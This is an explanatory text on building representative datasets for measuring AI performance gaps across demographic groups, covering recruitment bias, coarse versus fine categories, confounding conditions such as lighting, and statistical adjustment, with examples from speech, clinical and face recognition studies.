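A dataset can meet every size requirement and still not represent the people it is meant to cover. A confidence interval accounts for chance in sampling only among the people the recruiters could have reached. If they recruited at one university, the interval applies only to people at that university.

Suppose a speech recognizer is 95% accurate for women under 50 and 75% accurate for women over 50, and half of all women are in each group. Its accuracy for women is then 85%. If a company tests it on 2,000 women recruited at a university, 90% of them under 50, it will measure about 93%, with a confidence interval of ±1.1 points. That interval excludes the true accuracy, which is eight points lower. A sample of 100 women with the right mix of ages would have a wider interval of ±7 points, but its estimate would average 85% over repeated samples.

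The size of the error follows from two numbers:

error = (share of younger women in the sample − their share in the group) × difference in accuracy

In this example, the error is (90% − 50%) × 20 points = 8 points. The number of people doesn't appear in the formula, so recruiting more women at the university only narrows the interval around the wrong figure. The error disappears if the system works equally well at all ages, so the sample needs to match the group only on attributes that affect performance.

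Uneven recruitment can also create a gap where none exists. Suppose the system performs the same for men and women of the same age, but the company recruits its men at a community center where only 20% are under 50. The company will then measure 79% for men, and the 14-point gap between women and men will come entirely from where it recruited the men.

### What broad categories hide

U.S. health records usually sort patients into a handful of races, so Indian and Chinese patients both appear as Asian. In *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) measured the differences in risk score performance within these broad groups. They used 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to the emergency department of one Boston hospital, where patients could describe themselves broadly ("Asian") or more precisely ("Asian - Chinese"). This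 gave four coarse groups and 26 granular ones. Patients who chose only the broad label formed a granular group of their own.

The team examined five risk scores. Two were existing formulas based on vital signs and age, and three were models the team trained to predict whether a patient would be admitted, would die or need intensive care, or would return within 72 hours. For each outcome, the team calculated false positive rates, false negative rates and two measures of how well the score ranks patients.

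They then compared the standard deviation of the trained models' performance across the four coarse groups with the average standard deviation across the granular groups inside each coarse one. Variation within the coarse groups was larger in nine of the 12 comparisons (three outcomes, each with four measures), and more than twice as large in some.

Small groups vary more by chance, which could produce this result without any real differences. Movva and colleagues checked by shrinking the coarse groups to the average size of the granular ones and recalculating, and the same nine comparisons came out the same way. The check is good but slightly understates chance variation, because groups well below the average size add more noise than groups above it remove. Cuban patients, for example, made only 779 visits. Still, after a strict correction for multiple tests, every coarse group contained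 at least one granular group for which a model performed significantly differently than for the coarse group as a whole.

One cause is that some patients need admission less often than others in the same broad group. The hospital codes Brazilian patients as White, but they needed admission less often than White patients overall. The model underestimated their risk, so it gave them more false negatives and fewer false positives. Symptoms and their relationship to outcomes also differed between granular groups. Group size mostly had no significant correlation with performance.

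The study is strong evidence that "Asian" is too broad a category for these scores. But because all of these patients came from one hospital, it is weak evidence about how well the scores work for Korean patients in Los Angeles.

### Finer categories or larger counts

Finer categories divide the same people into smaller groups. If a system is 90% accurate on 700 people from one coarse group, the confidence interval for its accuracy is ±2.2 points. If those people are split equally among five granular groups, each group has 140 people and the interval widens to ±5.0 points. That is enough data to detect only gaps of about 12 points or more between any two groups. Finer categories also produce more false alarms. They can threaten privacy too, so Movva and colleagues left out diagnoses that occurred fewer than ten times in a granular group.

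A coarse category is therefore the better basis for a confirmatory test on a fixed budget, provided its members were recruited in the right proportions. The test measures how well the system works for the average member, but it cannot show that the system works for all of them, and the Boston results make that a risky assumption.

Designers can avoid much of this conflict by separating how they record categories from how they report them. They can merge fine categories later but cannot split coarse ones. In Boston, about 92% of visits by White patients and 83% of visits by Black patients are recorded with only the broad label, so those patients can't be divided further. The sensible default is to record fine categories, use them to plan recruitment, test the coarse groups formally, and publish the fine results as exploratory findings with their counts and intervals.

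A dataset should include enough people from a granular group to test that group formally on its own when there is a specific reason to expect the system to perform differently for it. That reason depends on the technology, since skin tone affects images but not audio recordings. In speech recognition, even race can be a poor predictor of whose speech the system will get wrong.

### How much the recruitment site can matter

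The finding about five commercial speech recognizers, mentioned at the start, comes from *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), by Koenecke, Nam and colleagues. They tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The interviews with Black speakers came from an existing collection, the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), and those with white speakers came from a Californian one.

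The researchers cut the interviews into snippets of 5 to 50 seconds and matched the two sets on the speaker's age and gender and the snippet's length. This left 2,141 snippets from each race, 19.8 hours in all. They scored each transcript by its word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) ÷ words actually spoken

The average was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, and every system had a large gap. Within the Black sample, the rate was 41% for men and 30% for women. Place mattered even more:

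| Site | Speakers | Median word error rate | Dialect density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
| Washington, D.C. | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 18% | not measured |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 15% | not measured |

Dialect density is the number of African American English features per word, so a density of 0.19 means roughly one feature in every five words. The researchers counted these features by hand in 50 snippets from each of the three sites with Black speakers. Snippets with a higher density tended to have more errors.

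A team that recruited only in Rochester and Sacramento would have found a gap of two points and might have declared the systems fair, while one that recruited only in Princeville and Humboldt County would have found a gap of 23 points. Either team could have had thousands of snippets. Koenecke and colleagues caution that they had too few speakers per site to tell whether the pattern reflects geography or just the particular people interviewed.

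Later work gives another reason for caution about the sites. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, ran OpenAI's Whisper on the same corpus and found a word error rate of 56% in Princeville, about double the rate at two sites in Georgia. But the Princeville interviewers used tape recorders. On 316 utterances by Princeville residents in a professionally recorded documentary, Whisper's error rate was 29%. The film had different speakers, some of whom may have spoken more formally on camera, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the tape. Li and colleagues also found that Princeville's transcripts were the hardest to predict from those of other sites, which suggests that its residents' language differs as well.

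Speech recognition has improved a great deal since 2020, but not equally for all accents. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. In each dataset, it compared a standard American or British accent with the accent that had the highest average error. The average gap ranged from 9 points for Irish English to 26 points for Vietnamese-accented English. The gap shrank significantly over time in only two datasets, and in one of those it widened again with the latest releases.

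Choosing the worst of up to 22 accents after seeing the results exaggerates the gap, for the reasons given in the previous section. This is less of a problem for the trend, since the researchers followed the same accent across all 16 systems. They began with 39 candidate datasets but could use only four collections, partly because several of the others had no accent labels or no speakers with a standard accent for comparison.

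*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines two specific features of speech rather than whole accents. One is leaving out "is" or "are", as in "she happy". The other is dropping the last consonant of a cluster, as in "tes'" for "test". Mojarad and Tang ran five openly available speech recognition systems on 10,036 utterances from 223 CORAAL speakers. Omitting the verb raised the error rate of the whole utterance, while dropping a consonant mainly affected recognition of the word itself. Larger or better-trained versions of a system made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

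The result for the missing verb is more reliable, because people checked those labels by hand. The researchers relied on software for dropped consonants, and even two human annotators agreed on only 60% of the cases they both coded. The systems were also small or old by current standards. The study still shows that a test set needs people who use these features in natural speech, because Black speakers reading prepared sentences in standard English would rarely leave out a verb.

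### Searching for groups that nobody recorded

Designers can only plan for the attributes they think of. Several recent methods search the test results for groups that the system performs poorly on and that the recorded attributes don't capture.

In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to detect an enlarged heart on chest X-rays, using a dataset of 223,228 images. They used an algorithm to sort the images into 15 clusters based on each image's visual features and the model's score for it. They fitted the clusters on one part of the data and measured performance on another. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the clusters, compared with 80% to 94% across groups defined by recorded attributes such as sex, age, race and other diagnoses.

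Some of the clusters made sense once the researchers compared them with the records. One of the worst contained many patients with pacemakers, an attribute that a designer could add to the next dataset. Other clusters had no clear explanation.

The range is wide partly because the method uses the model's own scores to help form the clusters, so images that the model scores highly tend to end up together. In the cluster with 61% accuracy, the model called almost every image positive, so it correctly identified 98% of the enlarged hearts but only 2% of the normal ones. This cluster describes the model's behavior more than a kind of patient. It was also the only one of the 15 clusters that differed significantly from the rest on a measure of ranking that doesn't depend on a cutoff.

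The same caution applies to an even more extreme result from the group's earlier study, *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025). Its search found 738 images of skin lesions on which a classifier was only 5% accurate. All but 17 of the lesions were benign, so the classifier must have raised a false alarm on nearly all of them. The recorded attributes had not revealed this serious failure, but someone still has to look at the images and work out what the lesions have in common.

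Other methods search through groups defined by combinations of recorded attributes, such as women from rural areas. There are so many of these groups that some will have bad results by chance. In *SubROC*, Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues (2025) searched for the groups in which a classifier ranked people least accurately. Each group was defined by up to four attributes and had at least 20 people. On a census dataset of almost 200,000 records, the five worst groups had an average of 25 people, and only one of the five was significantly worse on separate data. On a dataset of 30,000 credit records, none of the worst groups was significantly worse on separate data.

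When Siegl and colleagues favored larger and more balanced groups and corrected for the number of tests, the top five census groups averaged 6,753 people and all passed. But a search that favors large groups tends to overlook small ones. On a dataset of 690 credit applications, the same search for groups with poor ranking found none.

A gap can be much smaller when checked on new data. *Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) looked for properties of test questions that were associated with a language model's errors. The groups consist of questions instead of people, but the statistical problem is the same. One of 34 candidate properties was associated with a 36-point difference in error rate on the first half of the data, but only a 5-point difference on the second half.

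Repantis and colleagues propose that the evaluator fix a list of candidate patterns before looking at the errors, then split the data, select candidates on one part and report only those that hold up on the other. To decide what counts as a large difference, they shuffled the labels at random and measured the differences that remained. The standard Benjamini-Hochberg correction is the better choice for that step because it produced fewer false reports in their own simulations. In one simulation with 41 candidates and no real patterns, shuffling produced at least one false report 8.5% of the time, compared with 1.4% for the correction.

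Splitting the data also makes real problems harder to find. With 160 questions, a true difference of 10 points passed both steps about 3% of the time, and a difference had to reach about 36 points to pass 80% of the time. Any pattern that passes is a hypothesis to test in the next round of recruitment.

### Planning recruitment inside a group

Dataset collectors first list the attributes likely to affect performance within each group. Past error reports and subgroup searches supply some candidates, and members of the group and specialists in the field can suggest others. For speech recognition, the list might include region, age, gender, social class and first language. Collectors can omit attributes with no plausible effect on the system, since matching on them would cost money without correcting the results.

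The designer then sets either a minimum count for each value of each attribute or a quota, which fixes that value's share of the sample. Setting quotas for each attribute separately can leave some combinations out. For example, 100 younger women and 100 older men would satisfy a plan for 100 women and 100 men, with 100 people under 75 and 100 over, but the sample would have no older women or younger men. It is safer to set joint quotas, which cover combinations of values, for the two or three attributes that matter most and separate quotas for the rest.

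These cells can be much smaller than the groups in a formal test because they are meant only to give each group the right mix of people. If a group needs 683 people to detect a five-point gap, the designer can spread those 683 people across the group's cells. A cell needs a full sample only if it will have its own published result.

People recruited to fill a quota can still be atypical of their group. Women over 75 recruited at a computer course, for example, will be unusually confident users. It helps to recruit through several channels, such as clinics, community groups, employers, advertisements and random invitations by mail, and to limit how many people each may supply. Recording each person's channel is also useful. If accuracy is 95% for women over 75 from one channel and 80% for those from another, and there are enough of both to rule out chance, some attribute missing from the list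 is affecting the results.

Once the data is in, the designer compares the sample with the population it is supposed to represent. Take a company that wants one accuracy figure for its users aged 65 and over, and has recruited 400 of them:

| Age | Share of users 65 and over | People in the sample | Share of the sample | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 74 | 60% | 328 | 82% | 302 (92%) |
| 75 to 84 | 30% | 64 | 16% | 54 (84%) |
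| 85 and over | 10% | 8 | 2% | 6 (75%) |

The raw accuracy is 90.5%, ±2.9 points. The correction for unequal groups works for age bands too:

weighted accuracy = 0.6 × 92.1% + 0.3 × 84.4% + 0.1 × 75% = 88.1%

standard error = √( sum over the bands of share² × p(1 − p) ÷ n )

The interval widens to ±4.4 points. The eight oldest people contribute almost half of the variance, although they represent a tenth of the users. Recruiting 40 more people over 85 would narrow the interval to about ±3.4 points if their accuracy stayed at 75%. Weighting cannot help if a band is empty, and when only a few people are sampled from a band, it assumes that they resemble everyone else in it.

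It also matters which data the sample is compared with. A company's user data describes the people who use its product now and leaves out those who gave up because it didn't work for them. Census data includes those people, but its categories are often coarse, and it doesn't record accents or skin tone. A designer with access to both sources should use both.

Readers need the same information but rarely get it. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI medical devices approved in the United States, in which fewer than 4% of the devices came with information on race or ethnicity and fewer than 19% came with results by age.

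Mojarad and Tang give a useful account in one small table, which lists each CORAAL site with its recording dates, its numbers of men and women, and whether anyone coded social class. A reader can work out from it that 118 of the 223 speakers came from Washington, D.C., that interviewers recorded 108 of them in the 1960s, and that class is known only for speakers from Washington and Detroit. Someone testing how well a system understands young Black speakers in Atlanta today can see that the whole Atlanta sample is 13 people.

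## Handling lighting, cameras and other conditions

Even a dataset with the right people in every group can produce a false gap if its makers recorded the groups under different conditions. Suppose a face recognition system makes errors on 2% of well-lit images and 10% of poorly lit ones, whichever group the person belongs to. If 80% of group A's images are well lit but only 40% of group B's are, the error rates are:

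group A = 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 10% = 3.6%

group B = 0.4 × 2% + 0.6 × 10% = 6.8%

The system works equally well for both groups in the same light, yet B's error rate is almost twice A's. As with uneven recruitment, adding more people won't shrink the 3.2-point gap. Lighting is a confounder here, a factor related to both group membership and errors.

Conditions can also hide a gap. Suppose a second system has these error rates:

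| | Good light | Poor light |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 2% | 4% |
| Group B | 2% | 16% |

An evaluator who photographs everyone in a bright studio will measure a 2% error rate for both groups and miss that, in poor light, the system makes four times as many errors on group B.

### A gap that good photographs hid

In *Performance Differentials in Deployed Biometric Systems Caused by Open-Source Face Detectors*, Cook, Cuffney and colleagues (2025) had 624 volunteers each try two kiosks that photograph travelers automatically. System A failed to get a usable photograph of two people, and System B failed with 44. System B found faces with an older detector from OpenCV, a free and very popular image software library.

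To see whether the detector caused the failures, the researchers ran OpenCV's detector on two other sets of photographs of the same volunteers. Staff had taken one set at enrollment, against a gray background, with each person facing the camera and wearing no glasses or head covering. The detector missed 0.32% of those faces. It missed 8.36% of the faces in the other set, which came from System A's kiosk. For people without glasses or head coverings, a statistical model of the kiosk results estimated a failure rate of 0.28% for the lightest skin in the sample and 24.34% for the darkest.

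The 24% figure is rough, with a standard error of 8 points, because it describes the extreme end of the sample. The two sets of photographs also differed in more than lighting, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of any one condition. But an evaluator with only the enrollment photographs would have had two failures to analyze and could not have found the gap.

### Three ways to deal with a condition

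Barocas and colleagues distinguish three approaches. The second system above shows how much the choice matters if 80% of A's images and 40% of B's are well lit in real use.

To mirror real use, a designer collects images in the proportions that users will produce. The error rates are then 2.4% for A and 10.4% for B, as the two groups would experience them. The designer can't tell from these rates whether B's images are darker, the system handles B's dark images worse, or both. The rates are also accurate only if the collected images match real use. If the company collects B's images in December and A's in June, the season will distort the gap. For these reasons, Barocas and colleagues consider this approach suitable for exploratory evaluations but not confirmatory ones.

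Holding a condition constant, such as by seating everyone in the same light, ensures that it can't explain a difference between groups. But the result applies only to that light, so it can't rule out a gap under other lighting. Barocas and colleagues give the example of testing only people without glasses, which would not reveal that a system handles glasses worse on women than on men. Holding a condition constant is enough for a narrow hypothesis, such as one about a system at an office door where the lighting never changes.

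The remaining approach is to test every group across a range of values and report the results for each combination. For the second system, this produces the four error rates in the table, from which an evaluator can calculate the other results. The good-light column shows what a studio test would have found. Weighting the columns by the shares in real use gives error rates of 2.4% and 10.4%. Most confirmatory evaluations need this approach because it can show where a gap exists and where it doesn't.

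It is also the most expensive approach, and it still depends on the designer to think of each relevant condition and pick realistic values for it. If the darkest setting in the test is brighter than the hallways where people will use the system, the evaluation can miss the gap.

### Recording everyone under every condition

A crossed design records every group under every condition, so all groups have the same mix of conditions. Ideally, it records each person under every condition. If a man's beard confuses the system, the beard then affects both his bright and his dim recordings, and its effect largely cancels out when the analyst compares the two.

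For one group of n people, the standard error of the change between two conditions is:

√( [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) − 2ρ√( p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂) ) ] ÷ n )

Here ρ is the correlation between a person's results in the two conditions. The more alike they are, the smaller the standard error.

One hypothesis is that poor light harms group B more than group A. In the second system, it adds 14 points to B's error rate and 2 points to A's, a difference of 12. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 462 people if each person appears in only one of the four combinations of group and lighting. If each person appears in both lighting conditions and the correlation ρ is 0.2, about 197 people are enough. Most of the saving comes from using each person twice, and the rest comes from the correlation.

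Crossing doesn't reduce the number of people needed to compare groups A and B in poor light alone, because the two groups still contain different people. Detecting the gap between 4% and 16% takes about 94 people per group, regardless of how many other conditions they are tested in.

The kiosk test shows why it helps to test the same people on both systems. Of the 624 volunteers, 43 failed only on System B and one failed only on System A, and differences between two groups of volunteers can't explain that gap. The design's one flaw was that everyone used System A first, so impatience or practice could have affected the second attempt. Having half the volunteers start with System B would have balanced this out. Still, the order is unlikely to explain the result, because the gap is so large and a similar detector also failed on System A's photographs.

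### When there are too many combinations

Covering every combination of three light levels, two cameras, three head angles, two backgrounds, and glasses on or off takes 72 recordings per person, and few volunteers would stay for all of them.

Designers can start by holding constant any condition that is unlikely to affect one group more than another. Conditions that may affect groups differently should still vary, such as lighting in a test that compares skin tones, or camera height in a test that compares men and women, who differ in average height.

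They can then record a balanced fraction of what is left. Three conditions with two values each have eight combinations, but these four cover every pair of values once:

| Recording | Light | Camera | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | Phone | Near |
| 2 | Good | Door camera | Far |
| 3 | Poor | Phone | Far |
| 4 | Poor | Door camera | Near |

Recording only a fraction of the combinations makes some explanations impossible to tell apart. If the system fails only when poor light and the door camera coincide, all its errors will occur in recording 4, which was also made at short distance, so short distance will look like a cause as well. A fraction like this is safe when the designer has good reason to think that conditions don't combine to cause errors. If a particular combination is a concern, the plan should include it in full.

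Another option is to keep all 72 combinations and give each person a random 12. In a group of 600 people, each combination then gets about 100 people. The random assignment must be done separately within each group so that every group ends up with the same mix of combinations.

The designer cannot control some conditions, such as the weather, the years between two photographs and the size of a crowd (as on one test day in the UK police data discussed later). The designer can only record these conditions and account for them in the analysis.

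### Keeping a record of the conditions

Instruments give the most reliable records. A light meter held at the face measures the light falling on it, and a sound level meter measures background noise. Cook and colleagues measured skin lightness with a calibrated color meter on both temples of each volunteer, so the readings didn't depend on how a photograph came out.

Device metadata takes almost no effort to collect. Cameras usually store the exposure time, lens aperture, sensor sensitivity, camera model and date in each image file, though editing and upload software often deletes them. The exposure settings can be misleading about the light on the face. At U.S. border crossings, Grother and colleagues saw that dark-skinned travelers were often underexposed because of bright light behind them, and the metadata for such a picture would suggest a bright scene.

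With a written capture protocol, staff know what to do and readers can later learn how the data was collected. The protocol should state where participants stand, what they take off, how many attempts they get and what the operator may say. At the kiosks, marks on the floor showed volunteers where to stand, and System B's operator could start the capture but not answer questions. Staff should also record departures from the protocol, because a session planned for "poor light" may have taken place beside a window.

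Annotators can label conditions that nobody measured during data collection. They need a definition they can apply, such as "a shadow covers at least a quarter of the face", and at least two of them should label the same images independently. FHIBE, an image dataset covered later, has many condition labels.

Raw agreement can be misleading when a condition is rare, since two people who almost always answer "no" will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

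kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In the kiosk study, two reviewers labeled glasses and head coverings and disagreed on fewer than 1% of images. About 13% of the volunteers wore a head covering, so chance alone would produce 78% agreement, and kappa was at least about 0.95. (The paper's table of counts swaps its yes and no columns. The failure rates fit 79 people with head coverings and 195 with glasses.) If a condition appeared in 2% of images and the annotators agreed on 97% of all images, chance agreement would be 96% and kappa only about 0.23.

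Dataset creators should also check how well annotators agree within each group. Annotators may be quicker to call the lighting poor when the person has dark skin, and the lighting label would then partly reflect skin tone. Software that scores image quality can have the same problem.

### Cameras and elapsed time in two studies from 2019

The camera can change the size of a demographic gap. *Demographic Effects in Facial Recognition and Their Dependence on Image Acquisition* (Cook, Howard and colleagues, 2019) examined 11 commercial systems for taking photographs, using one matching program for all of them. The systems came from a 2018 test event held by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security. Sirotin (2021), one of the researchers, reported that the program's similarity scores for two photographs of the same person were higher for people with lighter faces, but the size of the effect depended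 on which system took the picture. Because the matching program was the same throughout, the camera must have been part of the cause.

Lightness was a better predictor of the scores than race was. Men also had higher scores than women when the two photographs came from different days, but not when they came from the same day. A test with a single session per person would have missed that difference. (A lower score causes a false negative only if it falls below the system's threshold for a match.)

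The matching software also mattered, not only the cameras. Biometric Update's *Race, gender bias in matching algorithm remain* describes a later study by the department in which 57% of the models gave lower same-person scores to people with darker skin, and glasses caused problems for 96% of them.

In the other study, from NIST, Grother and colleagues warn that race might not be the cause of the higher false negative rate for Asian people in the mugshots. Faces age, so two photographs taken many years apart are harder to match, and the time between photographs may have differed between groups.

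This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. In the mugshots from 2002 to 2017 described in an annex to NIST's *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), Asian men had an average of 1.64 photographs, compared with 2.10 for white men and 2.93 for Black men. If people whom the police book less often also go longer between bookings, the pairs of photographs of Asian men would show more aging. The annex doesn't give the intervals by race, but an analyst with the dates could test the explanation by comparing only pairs taken the same number of years apart.

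### Analyzing uneven conditions

This kind of comparison is called stratification. The analyst divides the data by condition and compares the groups within each part. For the system at the start of this section, both groups have an error rate of 2% in good light and 10% in poor light, so the gap disappears.

Reweighting produces a single figure for each group. The analyst chooses a target mix of conditions and gives each image a weight:

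weight = target share of the condition ÷ its share in the group's data

To give group B the same lighting as group A, each well-lit image of B counts 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 times, and each poorly lit one counts 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = ⅓ times. B's error rate becomes 3.6%, the same as A's. Unequal weights reduce precision, however:

effective sample size ≈ (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

With 500 images of group B, this comes to 300.

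The target mix can change the gap between groups when a condition affects them differently. In the second system, the gap is 8.0 points in real use. With A's lighting for both groups, it is 2.4 points (4.8% against 2.4%). With B's lighting for both, it is 7.2 points (10.4% against 3.2%). The plan should fix the mix in advance, because both adjusted figures are correct and a company that chooses the mix after seeing the results can pick the more flattering one.

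With many conditions, the strata become too small to compare, and regression is more practical. A mixed-effects logistic regression estimates everything at once:

log-odds of an error = baseline + group + condition + group × condition + person

The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p). The "group × condition" term is an interaction, which measures whether the condition harms performance more for one group than for another. The "person" term accounts for the correlation between images of the same person. Grother and colleagues recommend such models for unbalanced data, though they hadn't yet used them. Barocas and colleagues add that the models often depend on strong assumptions about how the data is distributed.

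The kiosk study provides a worked example. It had one photograph per person, so Cook and colleagues could leave out the person term. For OpenCV's detector on the kiosk photographs, they estimated:

log-odds of a missed face = −4.00 − 1.00 × skin lightness + 2.00 × glasses + 1.46 × head covering

Skin lightness is measured in standard deviations from the average, and glasses and head covering are each 1 for yes and 0 for no. A person with average skin lightness and neither glasses nor a head covering has log-odds of failure of −4.00, or a failure rate of 1.8%. Glasses raise the rate to 11.9%.

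For someone with the darkest skin in the sample who wears glasses, the same equation gives about 70%, but this estimate is not very reliable. The researchers left out interactions to avoid reading too much into 52 failures, so the equation assumes that glasses multiply the odds of failure by the same factor for everyone. Testing whether glasses cause more trouble on darker skin would require a model without that assumption and many more people with both.

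### The groups have to overlap

No analysis can separate two factors that always occur together. Barocas and colleagues describe a dataset in which everyone with glasses is badly lit and everyone without them is well lit. With 1,000 images, it might look like this:

| | Good light | Poor light |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | 0 | 200 |
| No glasses | 800 | 0 |

If the system makes errors on 15% of the 200 images of people with glasses in poor light and 2% of the 800 images of people without glasses in good light, the cause could be the glasses, the light or both. Regression software will drop one factor or return a very large standard error. The only remedy is to photograph some people with glasses in good light and some without glasses in poor light.

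Nearly empty cells are almost as bad as empty ones. If only five of B's 500 images are well lit and the target is 80%, each gets a weight of 80, and together they determine 80% of B's result. It is better to compare the groups only in conditions where both have enough images, and to state that limit with the result. Checking the counts for each group and condition during collection takes much less work than dealing with a gap discovered afterward.

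### Gaps that remain with a perfect model

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that differences in the cases themselves can confound comparisons between groups, just as lighting can. They claim that even the best possible model, tested on large and representative data, will usually perform differently across groups, because some groups have more of the cases that are hard to predict.

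Suppose a medical model calculates every patient's true risk of an illness correctly and predicts "healthy" whenever the risk is below 50%. It is wrong for 5% of patients with a 5% risk and for 40% of patients with a 40% risk. If 80% of one group and 40% of another have a 5% risk, and everyone else has a 40% risk, the groups' error rates are 12% and 26%. No better model exists for these patients, so retraining can't close the gap.

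Matching the groups on the model's inputs explains such a gap only if the same inputs indicate the same risk in every group. If an unrecorded factor makes the same symptoms more dangerous in one group, a gap will remain. If instead the groups differ only in how common the illness is, and the model doesn't use group membership, false negative and false positive rates will match across groups, though overall accuracy may not.

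Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting a controlled comparison alongside the usual one. It reweights the whole dataset to match one group's mix of conditions or inputs, then subtracts the resulting performance from the group's own. Each data point's weight is proportional to the probability that someone with those inputs belongs to the group. In the first lighting example, with 500 images from each group, B accounts for a third of the well-lit images and three quarters of the poorly lit ones, so the images are weighted by those shares. After weighting, 40% of the full dataset is well lit and its error rate is 6.8%, the same as B's.

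The result is more useful for detecting a gap than for measuring its size, because the comparison data includes the group itself. For the second system, the method gives a difference of 1.8 points, although B's error rate is 7.2 points higher than A's in the same lighting. When the groups' conditions barely overlap, weighting the whole dataset to resemble B selects almost nobody except B, and comparing B with itself will find no gap however the system performs.

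Pfohl and colleagues tried the method on models trained on Californian census data. Matching on inputs explained more of the performance differences between racial and ethnic groups when the model predicted income than when it predicted enrollment in public health insurance.

They also warn that a controlled comparison can hide a model's faults. If a model handles certain inputs poorly and one group has more of them, matching on those inputs removes the gap, whether the model is at fault or the cases are impossible to predict. In the kiosk photographs, a newer detector from the same OpenCV library found every face, so the pictures were good enough to detect the faces that had been missed.

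Selection bias is harder to fix because the missing cases are not there to reweight. In one simulation, a positive case has a 50% chance of entering the dataset in one group and a 25% chance in the other, while a negative case has an 80% chance in both. If half of each group were truly positive, 38% of the first group's cases in the dataset would be positive, and 24% of the second's. A model could fit this data perfectly and still give wrong risks for the population. The dataset alone would not reveal the problem, so the evaluator has to know how cases entered it.

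Quality checks often affect who appears in an image dataset. System B rejected 24% of people with head coverings and 5% of those without, so a dataset of the photographs it accepted would leave out many of the people for whom it failed. Cook and colleagues excluded System B's photographs from their detector comparison for this reason. Designers should keep every failed attempt, with its group and condition labels, and count it in the results.

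### When adjusting is wrong

Adjustment estimates how the groups would compare under the same conditions. That can be misleading if belonging to the group exposes people to the worse condition. In the first lighting example, the right figure depends on why B's images were darker. If the photographer happened to see group B in the evening, the 3.2-point gap comes from the schedule, and the evaluator should remove it. If B's members tend to work night shifts or have cheaper phones, they will experience an error rate of 6.8%, and adjusting would hide a harm that the evaluation ought to report.

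Barocas and colleagues argue that if a face recognition system does badly on hairstyles that are more common among women, it is reasonable to say that it performs worse for women, because hairstyle is linked to gender outside the dataset too. Recording hairstyle is still worthwhile because it helps to find the cause.

Evaluators need to treat lighting and exposure differently. They can usually adjust for the light falling on a face, because it is a property of the room. But the exposure of the finished picture depends partly on how the camera responded to the person's skin, so adjusting for it could hide a problem that a test of the whole system should find.

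Head coverings are a less clear case. Cook and colleagues note that operators can ask people to take them off, which would reduce failures. But the request is itself a burden on people who wear them for religious reasons, and a test without head coverings would leave those people out.

An evaluator who is unsure should publish both the unadjusted gap under real conditions and the adjusted gap, and explain the assumptions behind each. Comparing them can also help in choosing a remedy. For the second system, giving group B the same lighting as group A would cut the gap from 8.0 points to 2.4, and closing the rest would take better lighting for everyone or better software.

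## Deciding and recording who belongs to which group

An evaluator can group people by social categories, such as race and gender, or by observable properties, such as skin tone and hairstyle. The choice can change the size of a gap. Suppose a face detector misses 10% of people with darker skin and 2% of people with lighter skin, whatever their race. If 80% of racial group A and 20% of group B have darker skin, the miss rates by race are:

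group A = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%

group B = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%

The gap is 4.8 points by race and 8 points by skin tone. An engineer needs the skin tone figures to find the fault, but a regulator checking for racial discrimination needs the race figures, because group A suffers the extra errors whatever their cause.

Social categories are a poor guide to what a camera records. Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) object in *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics* that these categories change over time, differ between regions and may not reflect the range of faces in a population. *Skin Colour Does Not Define Ethnicity* analyzed more than 14,000 skin samples from eight populations and found that skin color often varied more within a population than between populations.

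Observable properties have their own problems. Barrett, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Skin Deep*, point out that researchers adopted skin tone as a more objective alternative to race, but that it also carries social meaning, which can influence the people who label it. Skin tone may also miss other differences between racial groups. Howard and colleagues cite a study in which face recognition made more false matches for African American people than for white people, and skin tone did not explain the difference. (That study estimated skin tone from photographs, which turns out to matter.)

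It is safest to record both race and skin tone when people agree to supply them. An evaluator can then report the performance gap between racial groups and test whether skin tone accounts for it.

### Where labels come from

**Self-report.** People themselves are the best source for identities such as race and gender. Bogen (2024), in *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, a guide from the Center for Democracy & Technology, says experts strongly recommend self-report. But it is expensive, because someone has to contact each person. Response rates tend to be low, and some communities decline or misreport more often than others. Payment can help, but it can also seem exploitative. When a contractor offered Māori speakers $45 an hour for recordings, advocates of Māori control over data saw such efforts as a new form of colonization.

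**Official records.** Existing records are cheap to use, but their accuracy depends on who filled them in. U.S. employers report the race of their workers, and may record it by observation if a worker declines to answer. California's police must record the perceived race and gender of anyone they detain or search. The Boston hospital described earlier codes Brazilian patients as White. An evaluator should find out who chose each label and from which options. Using these records also raises an ethical objection, because people may have given the information for a different purpose.

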